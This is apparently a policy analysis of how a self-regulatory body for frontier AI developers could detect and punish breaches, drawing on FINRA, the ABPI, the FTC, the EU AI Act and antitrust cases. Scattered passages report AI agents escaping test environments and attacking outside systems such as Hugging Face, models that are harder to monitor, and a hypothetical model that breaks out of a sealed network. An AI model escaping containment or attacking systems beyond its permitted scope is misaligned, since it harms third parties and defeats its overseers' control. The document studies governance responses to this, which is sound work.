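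The British drug industry has sanctions of increasing severity, up to expulsion from its trade association, the ABPI. In March 2023 the ABPI used the one just below expulsion, suspending Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, for two years. The company had paid for weight-management training for health professionals, which was advertised on LinkedIn. The PMCPA, which enforces the industry's code, found that the training was disguised promotion of the company's weight-loss drug Saxenda, and its Appeal Board reported Novo Nordisk to the ABPI.

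The ABPI's suspension of Novo Nordisk counts against the idea that a trade association will never punish a powerful member. The decision was probably easier because the ABPI could suspend the company for a fixed time instead of expelling it, and because Novo Nordisk still answered to the PMCPA for its advertising. The ABPI could therefore punish the company without giving up oversight of it.

The suspension did the company little financial harm, though. It lost its place in the association but kept the right to sell medicines, and it launched Wegovy in Britain that September. It had the best year in its history in 2023, when its worldwide sales rose by almost a third, mostly because of American demand for its drugs. The headlines were embarrassing, and some doctors may have become warier of the company's training courses, but competitors would still have learned that a company can prosper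 despite being suspended from the ABPI.

### Who could hold this power over AI developers?

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to the browser makers. Training and running a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. A provider could require developers, by contract, to stay in good standing with the self-regulatory body. If the body suspended Larch, the provider could begin by refusing it capacity for new training runs while still supplying the capacity needed to serve Larch's existing customers, much as Chrome dealt with Entrust.

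Some of these suppliers own part of the companies they would have to punish. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose the rent and reduce the value of its stake, so its threat would be hard to believe. Microsoft could credibly threaten one of OpenAI's rivals, but people would suspect its motive. Google and Microsoft also build models themselves, and Google, Meta and xAI have their own data centres, so a cloud provider's sanction would fall hardest on developers that rent.

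A code could reduce the conflict by leaving the provider no discretion. The body's board would decide whether Larch had broken the code, and if it had, the provider's contract would require the provider to act. Providers with money invested in the outcome would still have to sign such a contract, and competition law may restrict agreements among suppliers to refuse a customer.

Insurers have fewer of these ties. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways they can make a client more careful. They can charge a risky firm more, leave it to pay part of any loss, monitor it, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, and reject a claim if it broke the policy's terms. An insurer could easily make compliance with an AI code one of those terms. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

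Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because somebody else will pay for part of the damage. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail to control this moral hazard, and that some have priced risks too low to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. A developer also has little financial reason to insure against a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because it can't lose more than it owns. Ordinary policies typically exclude such disasters anyway.

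Trout therefore thinks insurers are unlikely to play this role unless governments make them. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together, and bar any developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. The nuclear operators' insurer is the obvious precedent. If a catastrophe at Larch would raise the other members' premiums, they have a reason to want Larch inspected strictly. Premiums would be hard to set because there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from, but even rough premiums would reward a developer for a better safety rating, as long as the rating reflected real differences in safety.

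Large customers could act without any new law. Nash describes how American trade associations began to impose their codes on suppliers and distributors as a condition of doing business. The chemical distributors' code told members to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. A government department, a bank or a hospital chain could similarly refuse to buy from a developer under suspension. For many tasks, they could find a competing model nearly as good, so switching would be easy, as leaving Entrust was for website owners. But they would need a published ruling to act on, and a customer that has built its systems around one developer's model would be reluctant to move. Customers also care mostly about the model they buy, and may not mind much what Larch does with a model it uses only internally.

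Developers could also sign a binding contract with each other, as the clothing brands did with the unions. Each would agree to arbitration and deposit money with a neutral third party, which would pay out if the arbitrators found a serious breach. On the figures at the start of this section, Larch would have to deposit about $1.4 billion, or 3.5% of its yearly revenue. Members couldn't avoid the penalty by resigning, because the contract could keep the deposit in place for a year or two after they left.

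The contract would need to say who can bring a case. If only developers can, they may quietly agree not to bring cases against each other, because each will want the same leniency later. The Bangladesh accord avoided this by giving the right to unions, whose members worked in the factories. No group is as obvious a choice for AI, but a code could name, for example, a consumer organisation, an insurer that would have to pay for an accident, or a union that represents the developers' engineers.

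## What must the state supply, and what does the law forbid?

Developers can write a code and set up a body to run it without government help. But a self-regulatory body that answers only to its members has a reason to enforce its code weakly, and the usual remedy is a public authority that can correct it, replace it or punish the firms directly. American law also limits competitors' power to punish each other, and those limits matter most for a body that would delay or block a model's release.

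### Why members prefer a lenient enforcer

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body that enforces rules against fraud on behalf of its members. Its main example is American stockbroking. A broker invests a customer's money and knows better than the customer how well the investment did, so he can under-report the profit and keep the difference. The body decides how often to investigate brokers and what penalties to impose, and the brokers then compete for customers under that policy.

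In the model, the body tries to make its member brokers as well off as possible, investigations cost money, and customers know how strict the enforcement is. Under these assumptions, the body investigates less often than customers would like. Brokers profit from this even though they compete with each other and customers know how rarely it investigates.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A broker earns a profit of 100 for a customer and could hide all of it. An investigation costs the customer 20, and a broker caught cheating loses everything. If the body investigates 40% of the time, a dishonest broker keeps the 100 six times in ten, for an average of 60. Customers therefore have to pay a fee of 60 so that honesty earns him as much as cheating. A rival who offered to work for 30 would get no business, because customers would expect him to steal.

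| Chance of investigation | Broker's fee | Average cost of investigations | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 8 | 32 |
| 75% | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Customers would choose to investigate every time. Brokers want the fewest investigations that won't drive customers away, which means an investigation rate of 40% if a customer could earn 32 from a savings account. This lenient policy gives the brokers cartel-like profits, though they never agreed on a price.

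Now suppose a government agency could take over enforcement. It knows the business less well, so each of its investigations costs 40. If it investigated every time, customers would keep 60 and brokers would get nothing. The brokers' body can prevent this by raising its own investigation rate to 75%, which also leaves customers with 60 but lets the brokers keep 25. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise found that the threat of government enforcement makes the body stricter, but only enough to keep the government out. The agency may therefore improve enforcement without ever opening a case.

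The threat works only if the agency could enforce the rules tolerably well. If each of its investigations cost 70, customers would keep 30 under government enforcement, less than the 32 they already have, and the brokers could ignore the threat. Similarly, whatever its legal powers, a government that can't test a frontier AI model or read a training log isn't much of a threat to a lenient self-regulatory body.

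*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model in a laboratory experiment, and its predictions held. This supports the model's logic, but an experiment with stakes set by the experimenter can't show how large the effect would be in a real industry. The model is also a little too optimistic for AI, because its victims are customers, who can leave if enforcement gets bad enough. AI can harm companies whether or not they are the developer's customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

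### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

The model is about how strict a body will be. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when individual firms do what they have promised. It uses records of US industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government.

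Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat from a regulator. Plants with poor compliance records, which a code most needs to change, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

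The finding about threats seems to contradict DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which a threat makes the industry body behave. Both can probably be right, because a general possibility that the government will step in may push an industry body to investigate more, while a threat aimed at one firm may lead it to sign a commitment and do little more. Ruvinsky, summarising the study for a general audience, emphasises regulators' monitoring rather than their threats, and reports Short's suggestion that activists can add to it. The firms in the study chose whether to make the commitment, so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that volunteers.

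This is mildly discouraging for AI codes, because developers signed the White House accord partly to avoid new rules, and no public inspector regularly monitors what they do inside their buildings.

### A supervisor for the self-regulator

Since 1938, the US Congress has allowed associations of stockbrokers to police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. One such association, FINRA, can expel a firm from the business, but it has to submit its proposed rules to the Commission, which generally invites public comment and can reject them. The Commission can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the Commission, which can reduce or cancel the penalty but can't increase it.

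The Commission can act against FINRA if FINRA doesn't enforce its rules, as it did in 1996 against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Two economists had noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices for many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Investors paid for that gap on each trade. The Commission concluded that the association had neglected to police its dealers and censured it. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

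The episode closely resembles the model, including the members' quiet profit from lax enforcement. It also shows the limits of supervision, because the Commission had supervised the association for decades, yet two outside academics exposed the problem using price data. A supervisor of an AI body would have nothing as convenient as a public record of prices.

No American agency has this kind of authority over a body run by AI developers, and Congress would have to create it. An agency could review a voluntary body's work by invitation, but the body could ignore the agency's criticism or withdraw the invitation.

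### A broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a broken promise without a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans unfair or deceptive practices. To show deception, the FTC must prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

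The FTC has used this power to enforce an industry code before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for online advertisers. The FTC could get a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception offence, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and large civil penalties become available only if the company breaks that order. A company therefore often pays little for its first broken promise, and even Google's fine was less than 0.1% of its revenue that year.

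An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to demand information from other organisations later. The agency also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It may intend to compare what the companies claimed with what they did.

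The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the probe (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). No charge against either company was known as of early December.

The FTC could prove deception most easily if a company had made a precise promise. Suppose Larch's website tells customers that outside testers examine the final version of each model for thirty days. Larch's extra week of training makes that claim false, and the FTC could argue that the claim mattered to a hospital choosing between models. If the website had said only that Larch takes testing seriously, the FTC would have very little basis for a deception claim. The accord's wording, that companies "should" have "robust" controls, is much closer to this vaguer statement.

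This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A developer that makes ten specific promises and breaks one runs more risk of a deception case than one that promises nothing specific, even though the first may well be the safer developer. Companies can also change a promise for the future, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, without having deceived anyone about the past.

The FTC could instead allege unfairness, which requires no promise. It would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the injury. An unfairness claim might fit an agent that breaks into other people's computers, but several of the known victims were companies or government websites, and the FTC would have to show injury to consumers. States have similar laws. Engadget reports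 that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

The agency's independence is also a concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House AI task force, which Engadget describes as more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it. He might still pursue the companies hard, and the subpoenas suggest he is willing to start.

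### A code with a statute behind it

The European Union ties its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to a statute, the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Thirteen independent experts led it, with comments from more than a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups, and finished in July 2025. AI developers influenced the text but did not control it, which sets it apart from the four voluntary codes.

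artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* counts 12 commitments in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright, with one commitment each, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The other ten commitments are in a safety and security chapter for the most powerful models, which only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide make. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

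The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and made demands that went beyond the Act.

The EU AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the European Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow it. This gives them less paperwork and a better idea of what officials will ask. Meta, which did not sign, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, must do the same for transparency and copyright.

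A signatory that breaks the code has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest proof of compliance, and the AI Office can ask what it did instead. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets the size of a fine, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written while the experts were still drafting the code.

The same analysis describes a free-rider problem. A company might refuse to sign because it expects officials to start with companies that made specific, checkable promises. The Commission can respond by giving the code "general validity" across the Union, which could extend it to companies that never signed. The Act doesn't define the phrase, though, and a narrower reading is defensible, according to the analysis.

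### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office could advise and question developers from August 2025, but its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also have a model taken off the European market. It has sole authority over these rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a developer doesn't face 27 national regulators with different views.

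The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their additional duties. His firm represents AI developers in Europe, and he had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

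On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

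Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said an investigation could follow. In the latest accounts, the AI Office was still asking questions, and it is not known to have found a breach or fined anyone by early December.

It may not have the authority to punish the companies for these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents for that reason, but a Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test and affects the European market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,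 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

The official's view is sensible, since an agent that attacks a live website is doing more than taking a test. But a court will read the exemption as written, and a developer with a billion euros at stake would certainly argue for that reading. If the experts are right, the code has the weakest statutory backing for internal testing and use, which outsiders see least.

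Staffing also limits the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strict enforcement. The report found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also complained that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, which would require the kind of capable government described in the brokers' model, and the money to fund it.

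CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue. This is a sensible way to begin with a new law. But the plants in Short and Toffel's study kept their promises when they were watched closely, and the AI Office is not yet watching companies closely, since it learns of incidents from newspapers.

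### What California gives private verifiers

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state approve private bodies that assess AI, called independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives this task to the state's Government Operations Agency rather than to the new commission that an earlier version proposed.

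By 1 January 2028 the agency must set requirements for applicants and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents its findings, has a damaging conflict of interest or loses control of its security. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved organisation may charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops developers from paying for a favourable result, but they still choose their own verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did.

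The law gives these organisations a state credential but very little power. It doesn't require any developer to hire one, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Critics had good reason to object, since a developer could have bought protection from a verifier that attracted customers by being lenient. Without that defence, though, developers have less reason to pay for an audit.

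A self-regulatory body controlled by developers could have trouble qualifying, because the agency must consider whether an organisation is controlled by the company it assesses or depends on that company for management or operations. If Larch helps choose a body's board, that body would have to explain how it could assess Larch.

Some of these provisions may take effect sooner and become stricter. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes an executive order, signed nine days after the law, that moved some deadlines up by about a year and raised the idea of placing approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

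### When enforcement becomes a boycott

A public authority would enforce these laws. Under a purely private code, developers enforce the rules against each other, and the United States has strict laws about competitors who act together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A firm that wins a private antitrust case can normally recover three times its losses.

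In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who wasn't a member. It gave him no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court said that such a joint refusal to deal would normally be an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty under securities law to police its members might have excused the order, but not when Silver had no chance to answer.

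*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) was more favorable to private associations. An office-supply buying cooperative had expelled Pacific, also without a hearing. The Court held that this was not automatically illegal, because cooperatives need rules and the shop could presumably buy its paper elsewhere. Expulsion would be automatically suspect only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. Whether there had been a fair hearing didn't determine if the expulsion was legal, though an association that offers one will look much better in court.

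Under these cases, the sanctions most likely to make an AI code effective are also the easiest to challenge in court. If every large cloud provider agreed to refuse Larch computing power after a ruling, Larch would have a strong argument that the providers and its rivals had organised an illegal boycott. Expelling Larch from an association that only improves its reputation would be much safer legally, but would do it little harm.

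Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, and a private group can't argue otherwise in court. Developers who agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. A rule requiring tests before release is easier to defend, since it can improve the product and help customers trust it.

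A state government can sometimes shield a regulatory board from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. The board sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto it.

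A mixed board might escape that rule if outsiders control it, but an outsider majority may not be enough to show that they do. FTC staff said in 2015 guidance that market participants can control a board without a majority, for example through a veto. On a twelve-member board that needs nine votes to act, four industry members voting together have a veto.

### Do developers need permission to cooperate?

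The developers disagree about whether antitrust law is an obstacle. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one. Those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

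The Justice Department's position is close to Lehane's. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports his remarks and those of other officials. At the FTC, Ferguson said more bluntly that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep small ones out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

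These speeches don't bind courts or competitors who might sue. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left businesses with less written guidance. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, agreed in 2026 that replacing the guidelines was key to giving businesses certainty, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he also warned companies not to "run afoul" of the rules on sharing information. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of an antitrust investigation may deter developers from useful cooperation such as joint testing.

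The antitrust risk depends mostly on what the developers want to coordinate. Woodward pointed to a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A warning about how an agent escaped its test environment looks similar to that kind of information. The statement does not cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as competitors restricting output or innovation, and that the existing law protecting joint research gives only partial protection.

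Congress may help with the easier half, which is sharing information. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that covers information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg's source said it had gone into the annual defence bill. The exemption would let Larch's rivals warn each other about a dangerous flaw in a model, but it's unclear whether it would let them agree to hold the model back.

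Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A favourable letter would help a body that sets testing rules, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

### Private bodies with public power

Congress could solve much of the antitrust problem by giving a self-regulatory body legal authority over releases. The Constitution limits this approach, because private people may help the government regulate but can't hold government power without government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal agency decided whether to approve them.

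The federal appeals court in Washington applied this limit to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA had ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, after finding that it had charged customers unreasonable fees. While Alpine was appealing inside FINRA, FINRA accused it of continuing the misconduct and began a faster process that could have expelled it immediately. The court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because Alpine would probably be out of business before it could win that review. The ruling was preliminary and let the rest of FINRA's case continue. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's further appeal.

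Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how much control the government must keep over a private regulator of horseracing. In 2020 Congress gave the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under FTC oversight. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that the FTC had too little say over the rules, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change them. In 2024 the same court upheld the authority's rulemaking power but rejected its enforcement power, because it could investigate and charge people by itself and the FTC became involved only at the end. Two other appeals courts sided with the authority.

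In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its new ruling on a telephone subsidy fund. In that case it had approved a private company's role because the company advised a federal agency that kept the final decision. The ruling is encouraging for closely supervised private bodies, but the order to reconsider did not decide how much enforcement power a private body may have.

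Suppose Congress let a private AI body block releases, and the body told Larch to wait a month because testers had not seen the final model. On the earlier figures, the delay would cost Larch about $333 million in revenue. If a federal agency overturned the order six weeks later, it could not undo the delay, and Larch would cite Alpine. The comparison isn't perfect, since a rich developer would survive the delay and Alpine probably wouldn't have survived expulsion. The body would respond that releasing a dangerous model can't be undone either, particularly if anyone can download it.

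Under current law, the safest arrangement would be for the private body to do the testing and recommend a delay, and for the agency to order it. The agency could issue a short temporary order the same day and hear Larch's objections within a week or two. But its officials would have to understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the private body. If they approved every recommendation because nobody on staff could understand the test results, Larch could argue that the private body had made the decision.

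## Would the planned self-regulator for frontier AI be credible?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body with no federal agency behind it. Based on reporting through early December 2026, outsiders have little reason to expect its members to obey a rule that would make them give up a launch, though the body could do useful work on incident reports and auditors. The original plan, from July, was considerably stronger because it gave the government a role.

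### What Hassabis asked for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokers under a federal agency. AI companies would probably pay most of its costs. He wanted it to have enough money to attract first-rate technical staff and buy the computing power for large-scale tests.

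The body would define frontier models as those that score above set thresholds on benchmarks it chooses. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share each model for review "up to 30 days before release". The tests would cover dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safety guardrails, and signs of deception. The body would consult developers on the early tests, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train models to pass them.

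Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis thought the requirement could also apply to foreign models and to open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a serious enough situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

Developers would hand over their models "up to 30 days" before launch. That is a maximum, so a developer that did so two days before launch would comply. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If developers have a say in that decision, they can prolong the voluntary stage by pointing out faults in the tests, since new tests always have some.

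The board's makeup is less settled than press accounts suggest. Hassabis wrote that it would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he didn't give them a majority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he envisioned a mostly independent board with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. His essay has no seats for the public. A board of eminent computer scientists would understand the evidence very well, but many of its members would have ties to the big developers.

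### How the government dropped out

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after he published his proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also have supervised the new body (Fortune, 2026).

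The Commission knows how to supervise a private regulator, but its authority covers the securities business, and its usual work does not require staff who can judge a test of a model's biological knowledge. It would have needed new powers and new staff before it could credibly threaten to take over from a lenient industry body.

The federal part then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House had told the three companies to find an industry consensus before the government got involved.

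Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a safety standards body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with the other two, The Straits Times reported. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

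No launch of the self-regulator had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. Most public information about its design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September, and the companies may have changed the design since.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The authority would support the outside organisations that test models before release and set standards for their work. It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide what qualifications an auditor of AI companies needs. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice.

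That last job could be more valuable than it sounds. Even without a fine, a published definition of "released" would have made it much harder for Google to defend putting out Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025.

Incident reports are harder to get. A company that reports an escaped agent gives regulators and victims' lawyers evidence to use against it. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a partial solution that an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended. Regulators couldn't base penalties on certain information that the law requires companies to hand over, but they could still investigate independently. The Standards Authority could promise its members something similar about its own penalties, but not about those imposed by the Federal Trade Commission or a court. A member's lawyers may well advise it to report as little as the guidelines allow.

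The White House accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so the power to decide who qualifies would matter a lot. But the companies that need auditing would found the body that approves the auditors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Anthropic, as one of the body's founders, would have a very large interest in whether Accenture qualifies.

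The people under consideration also have conflicts of interest. The working group has discussed Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser. She runs METR, which has evaluators inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI's training, so she could advise on the qualifications that her own organisation must meet. Another possible adviser, Paul Christiano, advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject as well as almost anyone. A good rule on conflicts could deal with much of the problem, but none has been reported.

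The group considered Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar for chief executive. Krishnan advised President Trump on AI, and Prabhakar ran the White House science office under President Biden. A shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Leaders from both parties might help the authority survive a change of government, but appointing them wouldn't determine who holds voting power.

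The working group was also still debating whether the authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If the authority only writes standards, it will depend on results that other organisations choose to send it. The reports leave open who may join besides the three founders, and Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

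The ratings in this table judge each design on paper, by comparison with the older self-regulators.

| | July proposal | September plan |
|---|---|---|
| Board independence | Fair: independent experts and open-source representatives; a majority of independents, according to Axios | Unknown |
| Public seats | None proposed | Unknown |
| Detection | Good before release, with the body's own secret tests later; weak for training and internal use | Fair: standards for outside testers, incident reports and auditors; own testing undecided |
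| Sanctions | None at first; strong later, when a model that fails could not be deployed in the US | Unknown |
| Coverage | Volunteers at first; later every frontier model, including foreign and open ones | Weak so far: three founders; other members unknown |
| State backstop | Federal oversight; form undecided | None at launch |

Some of the unknowns carry more risk than others. The founders could settle the question of the board in a day by announcing a good one in January, but only a government can provide a state backstop. Without one, the founders would have to base any strong sanction on contracts with each other.

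### A model that fails its test

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, joins the authority. An outside organisation tests Larch's new model against the authority's standard and records a fail, because the model escapes a sealed network and attacks computers outside it in 3 of 20 attempts. Larch adds some monitoring software, decides this is enough, and releases the model a week later without another test.

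Larch may not have broken a rule. The authority would set standards for testing models, but the reports don't mention a duty to pass. If Larch promised only to have the model tested, it has kept its promise. The authority may not learn that the model failed, since the tester might owe Larch confidentiality and a bad laboratory result may not count as an incident.

Even if the rules require a pass and the tester tells the authority, somebody has to hear Larch's defence that the monitoring fixed the problem, and the reports describe no panel for that. If the authority finds against Larch anyway, it could presumably publish its view or end Larch's membership, as most associations can under their own rules. Asking cloud providers to cut Larch off would hurt Larch far more but would risk an antitrust suit.

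Because the authority can qualify auditors, it could presumably stop recognising a tester that does bad work. That would not help here, because the tester did its job properly and the fault was Larch's. The authority may be unable to penalise Larch.

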